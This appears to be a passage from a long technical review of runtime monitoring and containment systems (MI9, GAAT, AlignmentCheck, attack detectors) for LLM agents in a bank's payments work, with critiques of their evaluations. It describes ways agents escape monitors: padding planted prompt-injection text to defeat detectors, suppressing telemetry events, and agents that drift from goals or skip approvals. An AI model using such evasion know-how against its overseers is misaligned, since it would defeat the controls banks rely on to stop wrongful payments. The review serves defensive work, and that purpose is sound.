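If 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector that scored 0.879 would have to cut its false positive rate from 19.2% to about 1.6%, without missing more attacks, for half of its alerts to be correct. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, one alert in 250 would be correct at the detector's current error rates.

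Precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A payments agent that spends the end of the quarter on disputed invoices could produce many of these difficult cases.

Assumed error rates can also be too optimistic. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) planned to send doubtful cases to a language model judge, assuming it would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of sound cases. In a test on 161 prompts, the judge detected 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of sound cases. If 2% of cases were failures, the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, would be 0.18 instead of 0.48.

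Real sessions add sources of false alarms that test sets often leave out. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that compares each incoming prompt with short descriptions of good and bad habits. Some false alerts came from automatic system notices that the detector treated as user messages. Wang estimates that filtering out these notices removed 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but a later section describes the results of this test as pending, so the figure needs confirmation.

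The same arithmetic applies to goal-conditioned baselines. If the bank has 40 agents with five goals each and compares every baseline once a day, it makes about 6,000 comparisons a month. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 60 false alerts. If one harmful change begins that month and the detector catches it, one of about 61 alerts is correct, and someone has to find it among the false ones. With records of planned changes, the bank could group the alerts that followed a model upgrade and investigate them together.

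### Unseen tools and transfer to new settings

Abbasi and colleagues next tested how a detector performs on tools that weren't in its training data. They used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces in which the tools vary by field, such as banking or medicine. To imitate new tools, they hid a growing share of the tool names at test time.

The detector that used the sequence of tools was the best of the three in the table when every tool name was visible. When all the names were hidden, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the detector that never used names stayed at 0.830. The second detector overtook the first when roughly half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. Hiding the names also raised the share of harmless sessions that the sequence detector flagged from 4.5% to 73.7%.

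Much of the problem came from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the sequence detector's false positive rate stayed at 7% or below, although its AUROC fell to 0.794 with all names hidden. This adjustment seems well worth making for a bank that often adds tools. Thresholds can still fail for other reasons, and Abbasi and colleagues advise checking them on local traffic.

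Detectors also failed to transfer between benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks in AgentDojo were detectable.

The most accurate detectors had partly learned to recognise how each benchmark's data was generated. A detector that used the full text of each trace had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, but the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training traces and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, and many other phrases also distinguished the two groups. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases that the attackers used appeared in almost every compromised trace and in no harmless one.

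Attackers could also control some of the behavioural signals. The detectors relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can increase by planting more text in them. When 1,200 characters were added to the planted text, the share of attacks that the 0.879 detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence detector caught none. The researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

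One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needs no baseline and no training on past attacks, and it works from the user's request rather than a goal declared by the agent. With the open model Llama 3.3, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark, so the result may be optimistic.

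Even so, most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be false if attacks were rare. Under its released decision rule, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 flagged 90.0% of compromised runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of compromised runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, which raised precision to 0.32, though with a wide margin of error because there were only 392 harmless runs. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 0.054. A bank therefore can't infer its own false alert rate from either benchmark, and would have to measure it on its own agents' ordinary sessions before letting such a monitor block payments.

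## Matching oversight and intervention to an agent's autonomy

The bank has to decide in advance how closely to watch each agent and how severely to respond when a check fires. Removing the payments agent's tools every time a detector fired would let false alarms repeatedly delay payments to suppliers, while only logging alerts could let a real fault keep costing the bank money. MI9 bases both the level of monitoring and the severity of the response largely on how independently the agent acts.

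### The Agency-Risk Index

MI9's Agency-Risk Index has three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). Each dimension has four criteria, scored from 0 to 3, so it can contribute up to 12 points. The index is the average of the three dimensions:

ARI = ⅓ × (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12)

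This is the same as dividing the total number of points by 36. Suppose the bank now lets the payments agent pay routine invoices itself and refer only exceptional ones to the manager. It might score the agent like this:

| Dimension | Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Multi-step planning | 2 | Plans several steps and changes course if figures don't match |
| | Goal management | 1 | Works within goals the bank has defined |
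| | Resource orchestration | 2 | Coordinates several tools that depend on each other |
| | Decision authority | 2 | Refers only exceptional cases to a person |
| Adaptability | Strategy evolution | 1 | Adjusts settings within one method |
| | Performance learning | 1 | Recognises simple patterns in past corrections |
| | Environmental responsiveness | 1 | Has set responses to known variations, such as split deliveries |
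| | Interaction adaptation | 1 | Varies its wording slightly for different suppliers |
| Continuity | Memory architecture | 2 | Keeps selected notes on suppliers |
| | Operational continuity | 2 | Tracks suppliers' habits across sessions |
| | State complexity | 1 | Tracks progress on the current invoice |
| | Knowledge integration | 1 | Retains standard procedures |

The payments agent gets 7, 4 and 6 points on the three dimensions, so its index is 17/36, or 0.47. MI9 has four tiers, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and a score on a boundary belongs to the lower tier. The agent is therefore in the second tier, which Wang and colleagues call "semi-agentic".

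If the bank then gave the agent full decision autonomy, with reports only afterward, the agent's decision authority score would rise from 2 to 3. Its index would be 18/36, or 0.50, and it would stay in the second tier. When the manager approved every payment, decision authority would have scored 1 and the index would have been 0.44, also in the second tier. The bank could therefore go from approving every payment to approving none without moving the agent into a tier with closer monitoring.

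A single debatable score could change this result. MI9 gives 3 points for resource orchestration to agents that delegate to sub-agents, and the payments agent sometimes creates a sub-agent to check deliveries. A stricter assessor might therefore add a point. With that point, full decision autonomy would bring the agent's score to 19/36 and put it in the third tier. The bank should have two people score each agent separately and look closely at any agent near a boundary.

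Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each needs a different kind of oversight: authorization controls for autonomy, behavioural monitoring for adaptability, and oversight of stored state for continuity. But adding the scores hides these differences. An agent with the maximum 12 points for autonomy and none for the other dimensions has an index of 0.33, the same as an agent with 4 points for each. The bank could keep the three scores separate and use each one to set the matching controls.

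Wang and colleagues also don't explain how behaviour observed while an agent is running changes its scores. In one of their examples, a customer support agent starts rewriting refund policies during live chats, and its index "recalculates to 0.71", which puts it in the third tier. Whole-number scores can't produce 0.71, since 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72.

### Tiering by what an agent can damage

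None of the twelve criteria measures what an agent can access. An agent that writes up meetings, remembers the participants, adapts its style to each team and circulates its notes without asking anyone might score 6 points for autonomy, 5 for adaptability and 6 for continuity. It would then have the same index as the payments agent, although its worst mistake would probably do much less harm.

An agent's access can also change while the agent stays the same. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. If the bank gave the note-taking agent access to the payments service, the agent's Agency-Risk Index might not change.

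MI9 does take stakes into account later, when the organisation chooses a containment level, so high stakes can lead to a harsher response to an alert. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring the context from 1 to 3 on business impact, financial exposure, regulatory scope, difficulty of recovery and time pressure. The £18,400 furniture payment would score 2 for financial exposure and, if the bank couldn't get the money back, 3 for difficulty of recovery. This is only a partial answer because the tier has already determined which monitoring modules are active and how often they run, and an inactive module can't raise an alert however high the stakes are.

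Srikumar and Nguyen propose matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They argue that engineering budgets currently drive these decisions. Partnership on AI bases the need for real-time detection on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether those actions are reversible, and the agent's "affordances", such as persistent memory and free choice of tools. The affordances overlap with much of MI9's index, but the index leaves out stakes and reversibility.

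*Recursive Governance* combines stakes and autonomy in a single score designed for banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

An agent's score depends on I, the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, rated from 1 to 10; A, its autonomy, rated from 1 to 5; and T, a weighted count of its tools, capped at 20. Each internal read-only tool adds 0.5 to T, each tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and each tool that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

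Suppose the bank gives the payments agent an impact score of 9. The agent has three read-only tools, another that edits supplier records and one that makes transfers, so T is 9.

| Agent and oversight | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent, a person approves every action | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9.0 | Lowest |
| Payments agent, only exceptions go to a person | 9 | 4 | 9 | 25.2 | Middle |
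| Payments agent, no review of individual actions | 9 | 5 | 9 | 30.6 | Top |
| Note-taking agent, no review of individual actions | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | Lowest |

Because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, more autonomy raises an agent's score more when its mistakes would do more harm. The payments agent rises through all three tiers as the bank removes approvals, while the note-taking agent stays in the lowest tier even with full autonomy. But the result depends heavily on the impact score, which a business manager assigns and a senior risk officer countersigns. With an impact score of 8, the fully autonomous payments agent would score 27.6 and just miss the top tier.

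A single score also doesn't show why an agent is in a given tier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), keeps autonomy separate from the actions an agent may take. It defines five autonomy tiers and grades twelve classes of action, mainly by how reversible the actions are. Reading data has no side effects, an internal note is reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. However, access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent considerably riskier, so the draft records data access separately.

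The draft by Hsu and colleagues includes an agent that handles payment exceptions at a bank. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal records, but the bank prohibits it from moving funds or contacting customers. The payments agent would need a different profile because it can release money. This approach lets the bank see that a new payment tool has changed the agent's permitted actions, even if its autonomy is the same. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested whether different reviewers would classify the same agent consistently.

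Tiering by stakes has its own weakness, because a low-stakes agent can feed information to a high-stakes one. The note-taking agent can't move money, but if the payments agent reads its notes to understand a disputed invoice, an attacker could plant a false account number in them. The bank should therefore assess each agent's stakes by where its output goes as well as which tools it has.

### What each containment level does

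MI9's four containment levels leave a running agent with progressively less freedom. Each would affect the payments agent differently, and each leaves some risk.

| Level | Effect on the payments agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The system records more events, and a person checks high-risk decisions | The agent can still search mailboxes it doesn't need |
| Planning intervention | It finishes the current invoice but can't set a new goal until someone has reviewed it | The current payment may be the fraudulent one |
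| Tool restriction | It loses the transfer tool and can read supplier records but not edit them | It can still read confidential data |
| Execution isolation | It works in a simulated environment where transfers appear to succeed | Real invoices remain unpaid until someone takes over |

Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels can't contain. Stopping an agent abruptly can corrupt its stored state, leave work unfinished or trigger unexpected behaviour when it recovers. If the payments agent stopped after sending a transfer but before recording it, it might pay the invoice again when it restarted. Stopping one agent can also remove a safeguard on others, for example when a bank blocks the agent that oversees risk for a trading desk.

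Milder measures can cause similar problems if they are badly timed. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a trading agent creates sub-agents at three times its normal rate during peak trading, so MI9 withdraws its write access to trading tools. If the agent was halfway through hedging a position, this could leave the bank as exposed as termination would. The payments agent could also lose the transfer tool after marking an invoice as paid but before sending the money.

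The bank can reduce this risk by choosing safe stopping points. It could make the ledger entry and the transfer succeed or fail together, or let the agent undo a ledger entry after losing the transfer tool. For agents that act without real-time approval, Hsu and colleagues require a defined and tested safe state to fall back on when the agent can't continue. Evidence for the safe state should cover how the system halts dangerous actions, preserves important data and reverses changes.

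Containment can also apply to a single action instead of the whole agent. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a system that replaces some refused actions with a safer default, such as a preview of the change, or refers them to a person. If the payments agent tried to change a supplier's account number, a clerk could review the preview while the agent continued with other invoices.

### Combining signals and choosing a level

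MI9's escalation controller combines the signals from the three checks, weighted by the agent's tier, to choose a containment level. Wang and colleagues leave the exact model to each organisation, but give its general form:

level = argmax P(c | risk tier, context, policy)

The controller chooses the containment level c with the highest probability P, given the agent's tier, the context and the organisation's policy. Wang and colleagues don't explain how to estimate P. If P is the probability that a level is the right one, choosing the most probable level can be a mistake, because the formula doesn't account for how serious each error would be.

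Suppose there is a 55% chance that closer monitoring is enough for the payments agent and a 45% chance that the bank needs to withdraw its transfer tool. The formula selects closer monitoring. If unnecessarily withdrawing the tool costs £200 in delays, and failing to withdraw it when necessary costs the full £18,400, the expected costs are:

- closer monitoring: 0.45 × £18,400 = £8,280
- withdrawing the tool: 0.55 × £200 = £110

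The bank should withdraw the tool, even though doing so will probably prove unnecessary. For routine reconciliation, where mistakes are easy to correct, closer monitoring could be the better choice at the same probabilities.

Wang and colleagues also give sample thresholds for an investment bank. For a top-tier trading agent during normal market hours, straying from its strategy by more than two standard deviations leads to closer monitoring, trading in an unauthorized instrument leads to restrictions, and exceeding 150% of a position limit leads to isolation. These thresholds are easier to audit than a probability formula, but a bank would need a separate set for each type of agent and each context.

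Adding up signals can also overstate the evidence, because all three checks use the same telemetry. If the records of several approvals go missing, the sequence rules flag violations, the authorization module finds payments without prior approval, and the drift detector may register a fall in approvals. One technical fault then looks like three separate warnings. Before restricting the agent further, the controller should check whether the signals result from the same missing records.

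For GAAT, Pathak and Jain calculated an upper limit on the probability of wrongly quarantining an agent, assuming that telemetry errors occur independently. With a noise rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 1.1%, the limit was 3.08%. It held in only 84% of 10,000 simulations, and they traced the failures to correlated errors. They then allowed for correlation, which raised the limit to 3.70% in the typical case, and the corrected limit held in 96% of simulations with correlated errors.

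Regulators have so far left these choices largely to banks. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published SAFR, a proposed framework that puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. According to Hsu and colleagues, guidance that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes AI agents from model risk management and directs banks to their broader risk management practices.

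### Escalation by counting violations

GAAT has a more explicit rule than MI9, based on an agent's recent violations. Its five levels are allow (0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) and quarantine (4). The response to a new violation is:

level = min(4, base + ⌊n / k⌋)

Here base is the starting level for that type of violation, n is how many violations the agent has committed within a recent time window, and k is how many violations it takes to raise the response by one level. The brackets mean rounding down, and the level can't exceed 4.

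Suppose k is 3 and the payments agent keeps committing a minor violation with a base of 1. If n includes the current violation, the first two violations produce alerts, the third raises the response to level 2, the sixth to level 3 and the ninth to quarantine. A more serious violation with a base of 3, such as an attempt to pay an unknown account, would trigger a redirect the first time.

The formula counts violations but doesn't adjust for how much work the agent does. In one test, Pathak and Jain found that GAAT wrongly acted on 0.9% of legitimate operations. At that rate, an agent performing 1,000 harmless operations within the window would collect about nine false violations, which is enough to quarantine it if k is 3 and the base is 1. An agent handling a tenth as many invoices would usually get only alerts. The bank could avoid this by using the share of operations that violate a rule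 instead of the count, or by setting a higher k for busy agents.

GAAT also has a circuit breaker that immediately quarantines an agent if it commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the usual window. With k at 3 and a one-hour window, the breaker would trip at the tenth violation within 15 minutes. But under the published formula, an agent with a base of 1 or more reaches quarantine after 3k violations anyway, so the breaker wouldn't quarantine it any sooner. In simulations with the formula alone, 2.63% of runs failed to settle at a fixed level in time, which Pathak and Jain attribute to violations arriving faster than their proof assumes. With the breaker, the share fell to 0.09%.

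A clearer benefit is that the breaker stays tripped until an operator resets it. Under the formula, old violations eventually drop out of the window, so an agent's level could fall without anyone investigating. The manual reset prevents this, but someone has to be available to do it.

Quarantine in GAAT is more abrupt than isolation in MI9. GAAT removes the agent from the message stream, invalidates its tool credentials and blocks its network connections. This is a good way to stop a compromised agent, but it could interrupt the payments agent between the ledger entry and the transfer. MI9's simulated environment lets investigators keep observing the agent, but the bank has to build realistic substitutes for the agent's tools.

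### Graded responses and false positives

Pathak and Jain tested the value of graded responses by replacing them with a choice between allow and deny. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate operations that triggered an intervention, rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They attribute the increase to borderline cases, with confidence scores between 0.48 and 0.52, which GAAT now had to deny instead of giving a milder response.

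This supports graded responses, but it doesn't show that they are the only way to reduce wrong denials. Pathak and Jain don't report testing an allow-or-deny system with a higher threshold for denial. They found elsewhere that separate confidence thresholds for different risk levels cut false positives from over 6% to 0.9%. Milder responses also take up staff time if someone has to review them.

*Recursive Governance* explains that a single threshold works poorly for drift because reviewing an agent and taking it offline have different consequences. Its system sends an agent for human review when the agent's drift score is between one and one and a half times the alert threshold. If the score is higher, or a review remains open too long, the system quarantines the agent. The payments agent could therefore keep working while someone investigates a small change in how often it opens delivery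 records.

### When telemetry fails

A monitoring system also needs a rule for cases where it can't verify what an agent is doing. It can fail closed, blocking the action, or fail open, letting the action continue. GAAT bases this choice on the operation's risk. In its security tests, the riskiest 18% of operations, those involving EU personal data, failed closed. GAAT redirected the 35% with medium risk and only raised an alert for the remaining 47%.

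Blocking greatly reduced the number of forged events that got past GAAT's controls, but it had no measured benefit when attackers suppressed events. Whether GAAT failed open or closed, 7.7% of omissions got through, while blocking reduced the system's availability by 11.5%. Failing closed doesn't help with undetected omissions because GAAT can't respond to them. Pathak and Jain don't explain why GAAT, when failing open, let through none of the omissions it did detect.

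For the payments agent, the bank could require a matching telemetry event before the payments service releases any transfer. A missing event would then block the payment even if GAAT didn't notice it was missing. But if the telemetry system broke down, all payments would stop. The bank could prepare a limited fallback in which staff release urgent payments to established suppliers and check them against the payments service's own records.

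### Passing containment to sub-agents

Restricting the payments agent won't help much if its sub-agents keep the permissions it gave them. If the bank withdraws the payments agent's access to supplier records but a sub-agent keeps its access, the payments agent could have the sub-agent make the edit. The bank should therefore withdraw both, and MI9 can do this by using its record of delegations to find the sub-agents.

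When a sub-agent commits the violation, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring its parent more closely to see whether it supervises its sub-agents adequately. MI9 can also contain several agents together when their combined actions break a rule. For example, one agent might change a supplier's account number while another pays the new account, so restricting only one could leave the other free to continue.

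*Recursive Governance* takes a stricter approach based on data flow. If an agent fails a validation test, the system blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. An agent's risk tier doesn't affect whether the system blocks it, so a high-risk agent can keep working if neither it nor any agent it relies on has failed.

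The two approaches can treat the same failure differently. If the sub-agent that checks deliveries fails, MI9 may only monitor the payments agent more closely, whereas *Recursive Governance* would block the payments agent because it relies on the sub-agent's results. Blocking makes sense if the payments agent is about to pay based on those results. If the payments agent can check the delivery records itself, the bank could discard the sub-agent's report and let the payments agent continue.

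Blocking every dependent agent also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose the bank's payments, procurement and reporting agents all relied on one agent for supplier data. If that agent wrongly failed a test, all three would stop. The bank could instead block only the actions that depend on the doubtful data, such as payments to the affected suppliers. It would then need records of which data each agent used for each action, and a map of which agents depend on each other.

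## How the combined systems performed in tests

Authorization checks, sequence rules and drift detection could each work well alone but fail together, for example if they all rely on the same missing event. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, and Pathak and Jain report that GAAT prevented 98.3%. The figures aren't comparable because MI9 was tested on scenarios written by language models and GAAT on a small system of working agents.

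### MI9's synthetic scenarios

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 scenarios, of which 671 contained an attack and 362 were harmless. They compared it with two combinations of existing tools. Both used the policy engine Open Policy Agent, one with OpenTelemetry and the other with LangSmith, a tracing product for language model applications.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
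| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Types of violation detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| "False positive rate" | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Violations with a warning at least one event earlier | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Attempts stopped before completion ("proactive intervention") | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

MI9 detected nearly every violation but stopped only 57.8% of attempts. Both baselines did much worse. At MI9's rates, if the payments agent attempted 100 improper transfers, the bank would learn about almost all of them, but about 42 would still go through.

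Wang and colleagues calculate MI9's "false positive rate" as the share of alerts that are false, rather than the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. This figure would be much higher in a working bank, where attacks are rare, than in these tests, where 65% of scenarios contained an attack.

The 0.0121% figure may also reflect a single false alert. If one of eight alerts was false in one scenario and none were in the other 1,032, the average across scenarios would be 0.0121%. If the percent sign is an error and the figure is a proportion, about 1.2% of alerts were false.

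The published average and standard deviation of the detection results, 0.9981 and 0.0440, match what MI9 would get if it caught every violation in 1,031 scenarios and none in the other two. But a system that catches every violation in a scenario also catches every type of violation in it, so the second row of the table should be close to 99.8%, not 94.41%. Perhaps some detections counted even when MI9 identified the wrong type.

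The attacks are also a poor match for MI9's purpose. Wang and colleagues designed it to catch goal drift, skipped approvals, escalation of delegated permissions and coordination failures between agents. They exclude from its scope harm from training data and problems that don't appear in a sequence of events. Yet 353 of the 671 attacks are data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model's outputs) or evasion (disguising an input so that a model misjudges it). Only nine are labelled as privilege escalation. It is hard to see how rules about an agent's actions could catch nearly all the poisoning and inversion attacks.

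### Whether the rule engine ran

A likely explanation is that language models wrote the results as well as the scenarios. In a version of the paper for a 2026 workshop, Wang and colleagues describe an evaluation in three stages, each carried out by one of Google's Gemini models:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs, which apparently record what each monitoring system noticed and did.
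- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the scenarios and logs and scored the systems.

None of these stages passes events through MI9's state machines, its authorization module or its drift detector. If Gemini wrote MI9's logs, they contain Gemini's predictions of what MI9 would do. On the workshop's checklist, the researchers also answered "no" when asked whether the paper includes computational experiments, although they answered several follow-up questions as if it did. The rule engine therefore probably never ran in this evaluation, although Wang and colleagues write that MI9's detection follows fixed rules and that the language model affects only the richness of the traces.

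If a scenario describes the payments agent skipping the manager's approval, a model with information about MI9's approval checks can write a log in which MI9 catches the omission, and the judge then counts a detection. This process wouldn't reveal an adapter that fails to record approvals or a timer that expires before a late record arrives, which are the faults most likely to matter in a real bank.

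As precautions, Wang and colleagues gave the judge a separate prompt and withheld the hidden labels that mark each violation. But the judge still received the scenario text, which the same model had written. The model that generated the traces is also listed as Gemini 1.5 Flash in one version of the paper and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other. The results in both versions are identical to the last digit, so at least one description is probably wrong.

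The exercise still has some value as a review of MI9's design, because it can suggest whether the event schema can record a particular kind of violation. Wang and colleagues also reasonably argue that synthetic traces let researchers study failures that are rare in real logs or dangerous to provoke in live systems. They could have kept that advantage by generating the traces with a language model and then running MI9's own code on them.

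### What the baselines could see

Even if the logs were accurate, the comparison would largely measure differences in what each system recorded. MI9 received cognitive events, such as changes of goal. The OpenTelemetry baseline received web requests, database queries and tool calls, and LangSmith received records of calls to tools and models. Both baselines used their default settings, but Wang and colleagues tuned MI9 to minimise the expected cost of interventions.

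Wang and colleagues attribute LangSmith's low score to its lack of cognitive events (an agent's changes of goal and uses of memory), where they believe most violations originate. But the OpenTelemetry baseline also lacked those events, and it detected 93.98% of violations. If most violations were visible only in cognitive events, the baseline should have missed most of them.

A better comparison would give Open Policy Agent the cognitive events and withhold them from MI9, to separate the value of the extra records from the value of MI9's rules. The workshop paper says its appendix includes tests with parts of the system removed, but the appendix contains none. The paper's comparison also leaves out two specialised governance systems, SAGA and GAF-Guard, because Wang and colleagues found no public implementation they could run.

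### GAAT's live agents

GAAT's evaluation is stronger evidence because Pathak and Jain built a prototype and ran it. Five language-model agents processed orders for an online shop, including personal data from EU citizens. The researchers configured one agent to break the rules on where data may go. They also injected four types of violation: missing consent, biased decisions, unauthorized access and transfers of data to the wrong jurisdiction. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, 25 of which were violations.

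| System | How it worked | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry and dashboard | Displayed telemetry, with no automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar | Checked requests against authorization rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Guardrails in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo | Checked each agent's inputs and outputs | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | Evaluated policies at one point that all requests passed through | 89.4% | 1.8% |
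| GAAT | Evaluated policies on enriched telemetry | 98.3% | 0.9% |

GAAT missed about four of the 250 violations and wrongly acted on about 43 of the 4,750 legitimate operations. From these misses, a standard calculation gives a prevention rate between about 96.0% and 99.4%, a somewhat wider range than the published 97.1% to 99.2%. The central gateway missed about 26 of the violations, so GAAT's lead is too large to be luck.

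Pathak and Jain report that the dashboard prevented 27.1% of violations, but it shouldn't have prevented any, because it had no automatic enforcement and took 15.2 seconds to detect a violation. They define prevention as blocking a violation before the operation is complete, and they don't explain how the dashboard could have done that. They may have used a looser definition in practice, in which case GAAT's own score could be too high.

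Pathak and Jain defend withholding GAAT's lineage records from the baselines on the grounds that lineage is part of their contribution. They also acknowledge that they used default configurations, didn't consult the tools' developers, and might have got better results from guardrails customised for multiple agents. They say Cedar scored low because it couldn't express the rule about EU data without first rebuilding GAAT's instrumentation. As with MI9, the comparison may show the value of recording more data rather than which policy engine is better. A bank that already uses Cedar might gain much of the benefit by adding lineage to the requests Cedar checks.

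The test also favoured GAAT by using known kinds of violation. It included nothing like a bank's payments agent paying a genuine invoice twice, or one that gradually stops reading delivery records. Pathak and Jain acknowledge that GAAT's prevention rate is unknown against agents that adapt to evade it.

### Doubts about the 99.7% figure

Pathak and Jain consider a second result, 99.7%, more representative of production. It comes from the 12,000 traces in which about 37 violations, none of them injected, got past GAAT.

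However, 37 is 0.3% of the 12,000 traces, so the figure appears to be the share of traces in which no violation escaped. It could be the share of violations prevented only if there were about 12,000 violations, or one per trace on average. Pathak and Jain don't report how many violations the traces contained. GAAT would have prevented 94% of them if there were 600, or one for every 20 traces, but only 69% if there were 120.

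The researchers also don't explain how they identified violations in these traces. When they inject violations, they know what the system should have caught. In ordinary operation, someone has to find the violations independently, or the count will omit any that no monitor noticed.

A third test has a similar problem. Pathak and Jain varied the share of operations that were violations, and the prevention rate fell from 99.92% at a 0.1% share to 95.83% at a 10% share. At the lowest setting, there were at most ten violations across all runs, so a single miss would have cut the rate to 90% or less. A rate of 99.92% is therefore impossible, which again suggests that they divided by something other than the number of violations. The decline is still a useful warning that a monitor may perform worst when many things go wrong at once.

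### Removing parts and adding agents

Pathak and Jain also removed parts of GAAT to see how much each contributed. Without cryptographic signatures, the share of violations that escaped rose from 0.3% to 5.7%, mainly because GAAT couldn't reliably distinguish replayed events from legitimate retransmissions. Without enrichment, which adds context to events before GAAT evaluates policies, the share rose to 12.4%, slightly worse than the central gateway's 10.6%. This supports the view that much of GAAT's advantage comes from its data.

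These comparisons are rough. The starting figure of 0.3% seems to come from the 12,000 ordinary traces, but replayed events are staged attacks, so the researchers may have compared the full system on one workload with the reduced system on another. GAAT's false positive rate also differs between tests. It was 1.1% in the tests that removed parts, 0.9% in the main comparison and 0.14% in the test that varied the share of violations, at the same 5% setting.

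For larger deployments, the evidence covers only speed, because the setups with 25 and 50 agents used simulated agents without live models.

| Agents | Median response time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with live models | 62 ms | 127 ms |
| 25, simulated | 95 ms | 178 ms |
| 50, simulated | 131 ms | 224 ms |

With 50 agents, the median response time was below 200 milliseconds, but one response in a hundred took 224 milliseconds or longer. Pathak and Jain's statement that response times stay below 200 milliseconds with 50 agents is therefore true of the median but not of the slowest 1% of responses. The five-agent figures also conflict with the paper's headline result, a median of 127 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 192. Differences in load might explain this.

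If response times kept growing at the same rate as between 25 and 50 agents, the median with 500 agents on the same three machines would be about 0.8 seconds. A payments service could tolerate that delay, and the bank could also add machines. Timing matters more if the response begins after the money has moved, and GAAT's response time is measured only from the end of an operation's span. GAAT could still block the operation if the span covered only the preparation of a request and something then held the request until GAAT responded, but Pathak and Jain don't describe such a hold.

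The simulated agents also show little about whether oversight "scales with agent autonomy", as claimed for MI9. Fifty programs that send predictable telemetry can test whether the monitoring software handles more events, but they don't change their goals, create unexpected sub-agents or misunderstand each other.

### What a convincing trial would measure

Neither evaluation includes an independent replication or a trial in a working company. Wang and colleagues write that MI9 still needs validation in live production environments, and Pathak and Jain leave enterprise deployment with 50 or more agents to future work.

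Wang and colleagues have released their prompts, scripts and scenario summaries, so others can repeat the evaluation. Doing so would mostly show whether language models give consistent answers. Implementing MI9's rules and running them on traces from real agents would be more informative.

For the payments agent, the bank could randomly assign its suppliers to three groups. For the first group, the payments service would enforce only hard limits, such as an approved list of payees and a cap on each transfer. For the second, it would add authorization checks and sequence rules, and for the third, it would also add drift detection and graded containment. The bank would record the same events for all three groups, so any difference in results would come from the checks. Assigning whole suppliers would keep a change of bank details and the payment that follows it in the same group.

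The main outcome should be the amount of money sent wrongly, measured from the payments service's ledger and suppliers' statements, because the monitor's records would omit any failures it missed. The bank should also count legitimate payments that the system delayed or blocked, since a system could prevent fraud by holding half the month's invoices. It should also record the staff time spent on each alert.

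Real fraud may be too rare to show a difference, so the trial would also need staged attacks. People who haven't seen the rules should design these attacks and direct any stolen money to accounts the bank controls. Even if a system stopped all of 300 independent attacks, the bank could be 95% confident only that the system would miss fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind. The testers should also delay approval records, rename tools and suppress events, because a monitor that works only with complete telemetry could fail during ordinary faults.

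Staff should examine a random sample of the tasks that raised no alert. If 1 in 1,000 of these tasks contained a harmful action, staff would need to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one such task. The trial should run for several months, to allow time for gradual drift, and include at least one model change.

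## How much human reviewers can oversee

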